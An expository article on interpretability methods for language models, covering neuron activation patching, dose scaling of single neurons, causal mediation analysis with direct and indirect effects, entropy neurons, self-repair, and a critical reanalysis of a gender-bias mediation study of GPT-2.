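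Their clean prompt begins "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear." A second sentence follows: "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence it preferred other continuations, such as "up". In the corrupted prompt, "lemon" replaces "apple", and the model predicts " a". The outcome is the logit difference, the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". They ran the corrupted prompt, restored one activation at a time to its value from the clean prompt, and calculated the share of the logit difference that came back:

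$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A share of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean difference, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative share means it pushed the model further towards " a". The share alone doesn't show which article is more likely after the patch. If the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a share of 0.5 gives a patched difference of 1, so " an" is more likely. If the two values are 1 and −3, the same share gives −1, so " a" is still more likely. The numerator of the share is an indirect effect, which the next section defines.

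Miller and Neo first patched whole layers. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out, and because the MLP in layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, they concentrated on layer 31. Neurons in the same MLP don't feed into one another, so Miller and Neo could patch each one separately. Restoring neuron 892 recovered 50% of the logit difference, compared with 49% for the entire MLP.

One neuron can match its whole layer because the layer's effect is a sum that includes negative terms. Patching the whole MLP shifts the stream by

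$$\sum_k \bigl(h_k^{\text{clean}} - h_k^{\text{corrupted}}\bigr)\,w_k.$$

Neuron 892 contributes one term, which pushes towards " an". The thousands of other terms added together push very slightly the other way. They could all be close to zero, or they could include large pushes in both directions that cancel. Normalisation and later layers respond nonlinearly, so the recovered shares of all the neurons in a layer need not add up to the layer's share, and the shares of all layers need not add up to 100%.

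It isn't clear why restoring the whole layer recovered only half the difference. In a run with only this MLP restored, later layers still get information from "lemon" in the prompt. When a reader asked, the authors suggested that a later MLP may add evidence for " a" that restoring layer 31 hardly changes, but they weren't sure.

The neuron's write vector offers a direct explanation of its effect. To produce the logit of token $t$, GPT-2 takes the dot product of the final, normalised stream with $e_t$, the same vector that represents the token at the input. Apart from that normalisation, a neuron with activation $h_k$ therefore adds

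$$h_k\,(w_k \cdot e_t)$$

to the logit. Miller and Neo call $w_k \cdot e_t$ the neuron's congruence with the token. The congruence of neuron 892 with " an" was far above that of any other neuron in the model. It was also high for " An", "An" and "an". This settles something that the patch could not, because a neuron that lowered the logit of " a" would have produced the same change in the logit difference. The dot product doesn't determine how much a neuron contributes on a given prompt, though, since a less congruent neuron with a higher activation can add more.

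The patch used a single pair of prompts, so they next ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They grouped the token positions by the neuron's activation and counted how often " an" was the top prediction in each group. The proportion rose somewhat unevenly with activation, until " an" was always the top prediction. Overall, the model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times. This test is only correlational. Zeroing the neuron at those 1,500 positions would have shown how often the prediction depends on it.

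They then tried to find similar neurons from the weights alone, by looking for tokens whose most congruent neuron was far more congruent than the second. One such neuron was neuron 1921 in layer 28, for " though". On the large dataset, the relation between its activation and the model's prediction was much messier than for " an", because the neuron also promotes " however", and every position where " however" was the top prediction counted against it. A stricter search required the neuron to be the token's best match and the token to be the neuron's best match, each by a clear margin. The five best pairs all showed a strong relation between activation and prediction. High congruence is therefore a good way to find candidate neurons, but a neuron can be highly congruent with a whole group of tokens, and an experimenter who records the logit of only one will underestimate what the neuron does.

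A follow-up, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), examined what activates such neurons. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number". The paper reports one attention head that activates this neuron in phrases about rank, such as "peaked at number one", and another that activates it for identifiers such as passport numbers. Two prompts can thus give a neuron the same value for different reasons, and patching that neuron cannot reveal the difference.

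### Scaling a neuron and finding the dose

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor $\alpha$ shifts the stream by $(\alpha - 1)\,h_k\,w_k$. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, and 2 doubles the neuron's output. Scaling tests whether more of the neuron's existing signal produces more of the effect. A positive factor keeps the activation's sign, and scaling has no effect when the activation is zero. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes how, as one layer-4 neuron becomes more active, an attention head in the next layer attends more to the first token of the text and the head's output shrinks.

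Because the shift depends on $h_k$, the same factor can be a small dose on one input and a huge one on another. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a unit that makes doses comparable. Let $t$ be the amount added to the neuron's activation and $\lVert r\rVert$ the length of the residual stream at that layer, measured on ordinary text. The budget $B$ is the dose at which the neuron's push is as long as the stream itself, and $g$ is the dose in units of that budget:

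$$B = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert w_k\rVert}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}.$$

For a hypothetical neuron with a budget of 100 and an activation of 2, reaching $g = 0.34$ requires multiplying the activation by 18. If the activation is 0.1, the factor is 341.

The next normalisation step discards the length of the stream and keeps only its direction. Liu found that write vectors are usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so the old stream and the push form the two short sides of a right triangle, with the new stream as its hypotenuse. If $\theta$ is the angle between the new stream and the write vector, then

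$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

For small doses the alignment is close to $g$, so doubling the dose roughly doubles it. For large doses it approaches 1. Normalisation also multiplies everything else in the stream by $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$. A large enough dose therefore breaks the model even if the write vector is harmless, because later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the text was.

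Liu's measurements matched this curve to two decimal places in six models. The main example, neuron 347 in layer 25 of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, can switch the model's answers from English to Chinese. The table combines the formula with the thresholds Liu measured for this neuron.

| Dose $g$ | Alignment $\cos\theta$ | Remaining weight of the old stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | English |
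| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.95 | Switches to Chinese |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 | Chinese from the first token |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.54 | Starts to collapse into repetition |

At doses between the switch and the collapse, the neuron changed the language on all 12 test prompts, and the model answered in Chinese even when told to use only English. Ten random neurons from the same layer, at comparable doses, never had this effect. A researcher would have concluded that the neuron does nothing after trying only $g = 0.1$, or that it destroys the output after trying only $g = 2$. Counting Chinese characters isn't a sufficient test, because near the collapse point the text is still in Chinese but repetitive.

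The lower threshold also depends on how many tokens the experimenter lets the model generate. At an alignment of 0.28, at least half of the prompts switched to Chinese at the first generated token. At 0.20, this took 96 tokens, and below about 0.18 the switch didn't happen. Once the model had started in Chinese, it usually continued in Chinese after Liu stopped the intervention. To test whether the neuron or the text was responsible, he gave the unmodified model a Chinese opening, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. The intervention thus directly causes only the first few words of a long Chinese answer, and most of the answer comes from the model following its own earlier words.

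Coherent control requires that the dose that changes the behaviour be smaller than the dose that collapses the output. Liu calls this a law but concedes that it is close to a definition, and its value depends on predicting both doses in advance. The collapse dose can be predicted fairly well, but the dose that triggers a behaviour still has to be measured each time. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of several models. In seven of them, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the output collapsed at an average of 1.4 to 1.8 budgets, though individual neurons varied considerably around those averages.

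Gemma 3 collapsed at only 0.31 budgets. Liu attributes this to its residual stream, which has nearly all its length in a single direction, so a push that is small relative to the total can still overwhelm the components in every other direction. The model's normalisation after the MLP also limits the effect of any neuron. Adding the write vector directly to the stream could reach an alignment of about 0.9, but in the neurons he tested, no activation up to ±80 raised the alignment above 0.19.

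The doses that switch Qwen3-4B's language are far from normal operation. Most of the neurons Liu studied had an alignment near zero before the intervention, while the switch to Chinese needed a push about a third as long as the entire stream. Such a large push is mainly evidence about the direction, not the neuron. To show that the neuron selects the language without intervention, Liu would have to test it at activations it reaches by itself, like the value Miller and Neo copied from the apple prompt.

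## Measuring total, direct and indirect effects

Miller and Neo recovered half of the gap between the "apple" and "lemon" prompts by patching one neuron. Causal mediation analysis defines exactly what such a figure measures. It also explains why the opposite experiment, removing the neuron's contribution from the "apple" prompt, could have given a very different number.

The method comes from medical statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when a study can separate an exposure's direct effect from its effects through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also hold in nonlinear systems, such as neural networks.

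### The drug and the aspirin

Pearl's example is a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery with and without it, while patients take aspirin as they please. A manufacturer who has found a way to prevent the headaches instead needs to know the drug's effect without the extra aspirin, because patients will stop taking it and the drug may then work less well.

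One way to find the drug's direct effect is to give everybody the same dose of aspirin and compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect, and its size can depend on the dose. The natural direct effect instead keeps each patient's aspirin at what they would take without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because the patient gets the drug without aspirin, while the controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is positive.

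The indirect effect was harder to define. Holding the aspirin dose fixed blocks the indirect route, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct one. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

Vig and colleagues carried these definitions over to language models, with the neuron in the place of the aspirin.

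### Four model runs

Let $x_0$ be the original input and $x_1$ the changed one. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation that the neuron takes by itself on input $x$, and $Y(x, z)$ the outcome when the model reads $x$ while the experimenter forces the neuron to $z$. Forcing a neuron to the value it already has does nothing, so $Y(x, Z(x))$ is the outcome of an ordinary run. The three effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x_1, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0)),$$

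$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x_1, Z(x_0)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0)),$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x_0, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0)).$$

TE is the total effect, NDE is the natural direct effect, and NIE is the natural indirect effect. Researchers usually average each effect over a set of prompts. Together, the three definitions use four outcomes, each from one run of the model.

| Run | Input | Neuron | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
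| Original | $x_0$ | Left alone | $Y(x_0, Z(x_0))$ |
| Changed | $x_1$ | Left alone | $Y(x_1, Z(x_1))$ |
| Changed, neuron held back | $x_1$ | Value from the original run | $Y(x_1, Z(x_0))$ |
| Original, neuron patched | $x_0$ | Value from the changed run | $Y(x_0, Z(x_1))$ |

Measuring the total effect requires only the original and changed runs. The NDE requires the original run, which also supplies the activation to insert, and a patched run. The NIE requires the original run as a baseline, the changed run to record the neuron's activation, and a patched run. The original and changed runs can be reused for every neuron, so each additional neuron requires one extra run per effect.

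The fourth run is activation patching with a counterfactual prompt, and the change it causes in the outcome is the NIE. In Miller and Neo's experiment, $x_0$ is the "lemon" prompt and $x_1$ is the "apple" prompt, so their recovered share is NIE/TE.

Ablating a neuron by setting its activation to zero in a single run shows how much the output for that input depends on the activation. Because the input stays the same, the result can't show how much of the effect of changing the input passes through the neuron. Zeroing the neuron for both the original and the changed input, then comparing the two outputs, gives the controlled direct effect of the change with the activation fixed at zero.

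### Restoring a neuron and removing it

A toy model shows what can happen when the input and the neuron interact. The outcome is

$$y = x + 2z + 3xz,$$

the neuron copies the input, so $z = x$, and the experimenter moves $x$ from 0 to 1. The four runs give

$$Y(0,0) = 0, \quad Y(1,1) = 6, \quad Y(1,0) = 1, \quad Y(0,1) = 2.$$

The total effect is therefore 6, the NDE is 1 and the NIE is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 3, and the other 3 comes from the term $3xz$, which contributes only when both the input and the neuron have changed. We measure the NDE by changing only the input and the NIE by changing only the neuron, so neither includes this term.

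In the changed run, $y$ is 6. Holding the neuron at its old value of 0 lowers $y$ to 1, a drop of 5, whereas giving the neuron its new value in the original run raised $y$ by 2. The neuron and the pair of inputs are the same in both cases, but an experimenter using the first method would report that five sixths of the total effect passes through the neuron, and one using the second would report a third.

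Both figures are correct, and statisticians have separate names for them. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the effect of changing the mediator under the original input the pure natural indirect effect. The total natural indirect effect is the effect of the same change under the new input:

$$\mathrm{TIE} = Y(x_1, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_1, Z(x_0)).$$

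The NIE as Pearl defines it is the pure version. Direct effects also come in two versions. In the toy model the pure direct effect is the NDE of 1, and the total direct effect, measured with the neuron already at its new value, is $6 - 2 = 4$. Adding one pure and one total effect always gives the whole:

$$\mathrm{TE} = 1 + 5 = 4 + 2.$$

In Pearl's equivalent statement, the total effect of moving from $x_0$ to $x_1$ equals the NIE of that move minus the NDE of the move back. In the toy model, the NDE of the move back is $2 - 6 = -4$, so the total effect is $2 - (-4) = 6$.

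The missing piece has a formula of its own. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes this mediated interaction as

$$Y(x_1, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_1, Z(x_0)) + Y(x_0, Z(x_0)),$$

which here is $6 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 3$. As Daniel and colleagues point out, an analyst who chooses one of the two decompositions is assigning this amount either to the direct effect or to the indirect one, and the choice is often somewhat arbitrary. Language models offer many opportunities for such interactions. A gated neuron, for instance, multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and an earlier neuron may influence only one of them.

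Two further toy models, again with $z = x$, show how far apart the answers can be.

| Outcome | TE | NDE | NIE (restoring) | TIE (removing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 2z + 3xz$ | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $3xz$: both are needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $x + z - xz$: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* takes a medical example of the second row from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins, which then attack the disease together with the drug. Neither does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. A researcher who only restored a neuron of this kind would miss it. In the third row the neuron has a backup, so a researcher who only removed the neuron would miss it. Doing both experiments takes one more run per neuron and shows which case applies.

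The two answers agree when there is no mediated interaction, and then TE = NDE + NIE. Vig and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own measure, which divides every effect by the baseline outcome. In their experiments on attention heads, the sum came close to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. But if a head carries only a small part of the total effect, the NDE is already close to the TE, so the sum will be close too, whether or not there is an interaction. Comparing the restoring and removing effects directly is more informative. They also did this, for all heads on one set of test sentences, and a straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance. The two effects were therefore about equal on average but differed noticeably for individual heads and sentences.

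### What the experimenter no longer has to assume

In medicine, these quantities are hard to estimate. A patient either receives the drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes needed for the total effect is always missing. Randomisation solves this problem for group averages. The NDE and NIE also require the outcome if the patient received the drug but took the same amount of aspirin as they would have without it, and no ordinary trial produces this. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

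Pearl gives a condition under which the separation is possible. Among people who share certain background characteristics, the outcome under a given treatment and dose of aspirin must be statistically independent of the aspirin that they would take without the drug. This condition, called cross-world independence, concerns two situations that never occur together. According to Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, it is difficult to test empirically and hard to justify from background knowledge. It does hold in causal models whose error terms are independent. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call Pearl's discovery of this "path-breaking". If nothing confounds the treatment either, the direct effect is

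$$\mathrm{NDE} = \sum_z \bigl[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid x_1, z) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x_0, z)\bigr]\,P(z \mid x_0),$$

which contains only quantities that a researcher can observe.

None of this is necessary in a language model, because the experimenter can run all four cases on the same text. The observational formula would often be useless there anyway. In the toy model, the neuron always equals the input, so observational data never include a case with $x = 1$ and $z = 0$, and $\mathbb{E}(Y \mid 1, 0)$ cannot be estimated from them. An intervention can create that case by setting the neuron to 0 while the input is 1.

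The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted a shorter version of Vig and colleagues' *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* in 2020. In the first of the published reviews, an anonymous reviewer initially objected that the paper didn't state the assumptions of mediation analysis. One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. The reviewer thought that residual connections, which carry information past a layer, might violate this assumption.

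Vig and colleagues replied that the assumptions are used to infer unobserved outcomes from observed ones. They had run every intervention on every sentence, so they had no outcomes left to infer. The reviewer accepted most of this reply and recommended "a clear acceptance".

An early neuron can influence both a later neuron and the logits through the residual stream, which would distort a correlation between the later neuron and the output. It can't distort the effect measured by patching, because the patch sets the later neuron's value whatever the early one does. The natural indirect effect (NIE) for a given prompt pair can therefore be calculated by subtraction. Statistical uncertainty arises only when a researcher generalises from the tested prompts to others.

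### Neurons that feed other neurons

The indirect effects of individual neurons may not add up to the total effect. Suppose that neuron A copies the input, neuron B in a later layer copies A, and the outcome copies B. Moving the input from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1. Patching A alone gives a natural indirect effect (NIE) of 1, since B follows A, and patching B alone also gives 1. The two indirect effects add up to twice the total because the same path runs through both neurons and is counted twice.

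The sum of single-neuron effects can also be far too small. In the gender-bias experiments on GPT-2, which the next section describes, the individual effects add up to only a few percent of the effect of patching all units together. A neuron that works only in combination with others has a small NIE when patched alone, like the neuron in the second row of the table above. For both reasons, a researcher can't treat single-neuron effects as shares of the total effect. Patching a set of neurons together gives the set's joint NIE, which by definition equals the total effect if the set intercepts every route from the changed word to the output.

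Pearl proposes isolating one route by changing the inputs to particular functions without fixing the variables. For example, we can measure the effect of A that doesn't pass through B by patching A and holding B at its activation from the original run. In the chain above, that effect is 0. Interpretability researchers call this path patching. Pearl notes that some path-specific effects can't be estimated from data on people even when all the error terms are independent, but in a language model measuring them only requires more runs.

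The ambiguity about interactions remains even with the runs in hand, and it grows with the number of mediators. For two mediators, one of which can affect the other, Daniel and colleagues distinguish four paths: through neither, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each path's effect has eight versions, depending on how one sets everything outside the path. Of the 4,096 ways to choose one version for each path, 24 add up to the total effect. Daniel and colleagues consider it impractical to compare all the decompositions even for three mediators, and a language model has hundreds of thousands of mediators. They suggest concentrating on the effects of greatest interest, or on a coarser division with one effect per mediator.

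### The effect depends on the pair of prompts

Every quantity above compares two inputs, so a neuron's indirect effect is defined only for a particular change of text. Swapping the two prompts changes its value. If the toy experiment starts at $x = 1$ and moves to 0, its NIE is −5, the removing effect with the sign reversed. A paper that reports a neuron's NIE therefore also has to report which prompt was the baseline.

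The NeurIPS reviewer asked how to test whether a neuron encodes one topic out of twenty. The definitions still apply, but there are 380 ordered pairs of topics, each with its own effect. A neuron that separates sport from politics may take the same value on physics and chemistry texts. Averaging over all pairs hides this difference between pairs, and testing only one pair may fail to detect the neuron at all.

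The outcome's scale matters too, because an interaction on one scale can disappear on another. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference. Suppose that changing only the input raises the logit difference by 1, changing only the neuron also raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 2. There is no interaction in logits. If the outcome is instead the probability ratio, with a baseline of 1, the separate changes raise it by 1.72 each and the joint change raises it by 6.39. The two separate effects now add up to 2.95 less than the total effect, even though the model's computation is the same. This is one reason to prefer logit differences, because the residual stream is a sum and logits are closer to a linear function of that sum than probabilities are.

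### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In much interpretability work on transformers, "direct effect" means the part of a neuron's effect that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. This differs from the NDE, which is the part of the input's effect that does not pass through the neuron. A high NDE means that the neuron is unimportant for the change in input, whereas a high direct effect in the other sense means that the neuron itself affects the prediction.

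The direct effect is usually quick to compute. If the experimenter holds the outputs of all later layers fixed and treats the final normalisation as a constant, it is proportional to the change in activation times $w_k \cdot e_t$, the neuron's congruence with the token. The indirect effect is the rest of the neuron's effect on the logits, which passes through later attention heads and neurons.

A neuron can have a large NIE and no direct effect on the logits. For example, a neuron that marks "secretaries" as plural in the middle of a sentence can influence the verb only through later attention heads, so a table of its dot products with the vocabulary would not reveal its role.

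### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Treating the normalisation as a constant removes the whole effect of some neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a group of them, called entropy neurons, which change how confident the model is without changing which token it predicts. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.) Their write vectors lie mostly in the effective null space of the final matrix, meaning the directions that barely affect its output, so $w_k \cdot e_t$ is close to zero for every token.

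Entropy neurons affect the prediction by lengthening the residual stream before the final normalisation. Suppose the stream has length 4 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to it. The new length is 5, so after normalisation the stream's original contents are four fifths of the size they would have been. If two tokens' logits differed by 2, they now differ by 1.6. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the more likely token falls from 88% to 83%. The top prediction stays the same, so an experimenter who records only that will see no effect from an intervention of any size that leaves the rest of the model intact.

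*Confidence Regulation Neurons* identifies candidates from the weights by calculating the fraction of each write vector's length that lies in this null space. In GPT-2 small, the neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest effects through the normalisation. The last layer of Llama 2 7B contains a similar group. Measuring these effects is a form of mediation analysis, with the neuron as the cause and the normalisation as the mediator. Changing the neuron while holding the normalisation fixed measures the part of the neuron's effect that bypasses the normalisation, which is zero for an ideal entropy neuron. Because the normalisation comes after the last layer, defining the second kind of direct effect as one that "avoids later layers" is incomplete unless the researcher also says whether the normalisation was free to change.

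### Self-repair

Later layers can also counteract an ablation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component adds 1.5 only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first removes its direct contribution of 2 but lowers the logit by only 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at the final output would conclude that the first component hardly matters.

*The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, compared these two quantities for whole attention layers. When they ablated one layer, a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token, and can lower it less when an ablation has weakened that token. The models compensated even though they were trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and would have given the network an obvious reason to develop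 backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablations of individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The rest of the model usually compensated only partly for the missing head, but the amount varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation scales up everything that remains, including other components' contributions to the same answer. This is the reverse of how entropy neurons work, and it requires no backup component. Another part came from small sets of neurons that had been suppressing the answer and suppressed it less once the head was removed.

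These experiments removed whole heads or layers. A single neuron usually adds much less to the residual stream, so the amount of compensation may differ. Later layers can still respond to the change, whether the neuron is ablated or patched with a value from a matched prompt, and the total effect includes their response. When a neuron's direct effect on the logits is large and its total effect is small, the difference measures how much later layers offset the direct effect. To find which components were responsible, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original values, one at a time.

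## Mediation studies of gender bias

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models to look for the units that carry a gender stereotype. GPT-2 is about seven times as likely to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" as with "he".

### The prompts and the outcome

Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts by filling 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ cried because", with 169 professions. The professions came from an earlier word list, for which crowdworkers had rated how male or female each word is by definition, like "actress", or by stereotype, like "nurse". Vig and colleagues kept only the professions that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. They tested five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled one with 82 million parameters and 6 layers to GPT-2 XL, with 1.56 billion parameters and 48 layers.

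The outcome is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}.$$

For the prompt "The nurse said that", the bias measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the model favors the stereotypical pronoun. The changed prompt replaces the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever goes against the stereotype.

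| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The ratio varies widely between prompts, so Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the baseline. The total effect here is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

This number reflects the definition of "man" as well as the stereotype about nurses. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that" would still have a total effect of $13.1/1 - 1 = 12.1$, because it would still give "he" a higher probability than "she" when "man" replaced "nurse". On a logarithmic scale, where the two parts add up, the gap between the prompts is 4.5, of which 2.6 comes from "man" and only about 2.0 from "nurse". A unit with a large indirect effect may therefore encode the definition of "man" and have little to do with the stereotype. Replacing "nurse"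 with a profession that has the opposite stereotype, such as "doctor", would avoid this problem.

The results also depend on the template. With "man" as the subject, "he" was 3 times as likely as "she" in one template and 55 times as likely in another. The total effect still reflects some stereotyping. Across professions, its logarithm correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.35 to 0.45.

### The size of the total effect

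The total effect, averaged over all the prompts, was between 97 and 225 in the five trained models and 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. Training therefore produces the effect, as one would expect, since random weights contain no information about what words mean.

Vig and colleagues also split the result by stereotype. For GPT-2 small, they report an effect of 129.4 for female-stereotyped professions and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones, and they suggest that society has a narrower view of women's professions. These labels look reversed. Their list contains 29 female-stereotyped professions and 130 male-stereotyped ones, so the weighted average should be about 36, but the reported overall effect is 112.3. Swapping the labels gives about 109. The same swap for GPT-2 XL gives 225, which matches the published overall figure. Perhaps "female" in that table refers to the replacement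 word, since male-stereotyped professions are replaced with "woman".

Vig et al. (2020) report that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The evidence comes mainly from Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. On Winobias, the total effect rose from 0.12 in the distilled GPT-2 to 1.05 in GPT-2 XL. On the profession prompts, the effect showed no steady trend with size within GPT-2, and it shrank with size in two other families, from 3.7 in BERT-base to 1.8 in BERT-large and from 29.6 in RoBERTa-base to 1.8 in RoBERTa-large.

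### Four percent of the units

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a word's representation in a layer, not MLP hidden neurons. This definition fits the residual stream best, but it could also describe an MLP's output, and it is unclear from the article which of the two the experimenters overwrote. In either case, the effects of individual neurons depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

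Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each coordinate at the profession word by setting it to its value from the prompt with "man" or "woman". In every GPT-2 model, the largest effects were in the word embedding, which they count as layer 0, and in the first layer after it. The effects then fell sharply and rose a little in the middle layers, except in the random model, where they did not rise.

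They also patched groups of coordinates in GPT-2 small, adding 96 at a time in order of their individual effects. About 4% of the coordinates were enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of those came from layers 0 and 1. Many of the remaining coordinates reduced the effect when added.

The effect is concentrated in relatively few coordinates, but less so than "4% of the model" suggests. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so the embedding and the 12 layers have 9,984 coordinates at one word, and 4% of these is about 400. Patching the whole embedding would reproduce the full effect in any model, because replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. In GPT-2 small, this takes 768 coordinates, or under 8% of the total. The experiment shows that about half as many are enough if they are chosen well.

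The same point helps explain why the early layers dominate. The two prompts differ in one word, and at layer 0 all of that difference is in the word's embedding. In later layers, attention has already copied some information about the word to later positions, where a patch at the profession word can't change it. The early peak therefore partly results from where the experimenters intervened, and it doesn't show that the model stores its stereotypes in the first two layers.

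In a map of the effects, Vig and colleagues also noticed that when a coordinate had an effect in one layer, the coordinate with the same number often had a similar effect in the next. They attributed this to residual connections. When they compared the pattern with what they got after shuffling the numbering, the match between neighbouring layers was less random in higher layers. All layers write to the same coordinates of the residual stream, whereas hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily in each layer and so could show this pattern only by accident.

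Vig and colleagues also tested Transformer-XL, XLNet, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and none of them had GPT-2's sharp drop in effects after the embedding. In most of them the effects declined gradually towards zero, with some fluctuation, but in Transformer-XL they rose steadily through the first third of the layers. Some of these models also had much greater variance between prompts. The researchers say they have no compelling theory of the differences.

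Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version, in which "person" replaces the profession and the outcome is based on the probability of "they". The total effects were far smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from distilled to large. The coordinates with the largest effects were also spread across layers, with only about 30 of the top 100 in GPT-2 small falling in layers 0 and 1. The team takes this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. This is weak evidence, because "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to the accountant or to other people, and the probability of "they" doesn't distinguish between the two. The shorter NeurIPS paper adds that the templates cover only English and that the findings may not hold for other languages.

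### Do the units work together?

Patching all coordinates at once gives the total effect by definition. In GPT-2 small, this effect was 112.3, while the separate effects of the coordinates added up to 4.0. One might expect the two figures to be about equal if each coordinate contributed independently. Vig and colleagues concluded that the coordinates amplify one another's effects.

The choice of outcome could produce much of this gap without any such amplification, because effects that simply add up in logits compound in a probability ratio. To see how far this goes, suppose that the patches are independent in log-odds, meaning that their effects on $\ln y$ add up. Then

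$$1 + \mathrm{NIE}_{\text{all}} = \prod_i (1 + \mathrm{NIE}_i) \approx e^{\sum_i \mathrm{NIE}_i},$$

where the approximation is good if each single effect is small. For GPT-2 small this predicts a joint effect of $e^{4.0} - 1 \approx 54$, about half the measured one. The next table repeats the calculation for all five sizes. The first two columns of numbers are from Vig and colleagues, and the other two are rough arithmetic that doesn't appear in their article.

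| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | $e^{\text{sum}} - 1$ | Joint effect ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 | 0.15 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 | 3.6 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7.2 | 14 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 | 13 |

Compounding explains most of the gap in GPT-2 small and medium. It predicts far too much in the distilled model and leaves a factor of about 13 unexplained in the two largest models.

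The errors could have several causes. One is that the published figures are averages over prompts, and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average when effects vary across prompts. If the separate effects added up to 2 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, their average would still be 4.0, but the predicted joint effect would be 204 instead of 54. Such variation could easily explain the shortfall in GPT-2 small and medium, but it would have to be very large to explain the one in GPT-2 large.

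Two other errors go in the opposite direction. A coordinate that triples the ratio by itself adds 2 to the sum but only 1.1 to the log-odds, so the approximation is too high when a few single effects are large. The sum also counts some effects more than once, since the same path can run through coordinates in several layers. Either error could explain the distilled model's result, but correcting for them would lower the prediction further, which makes the shortfall in the largest models harder to explain.

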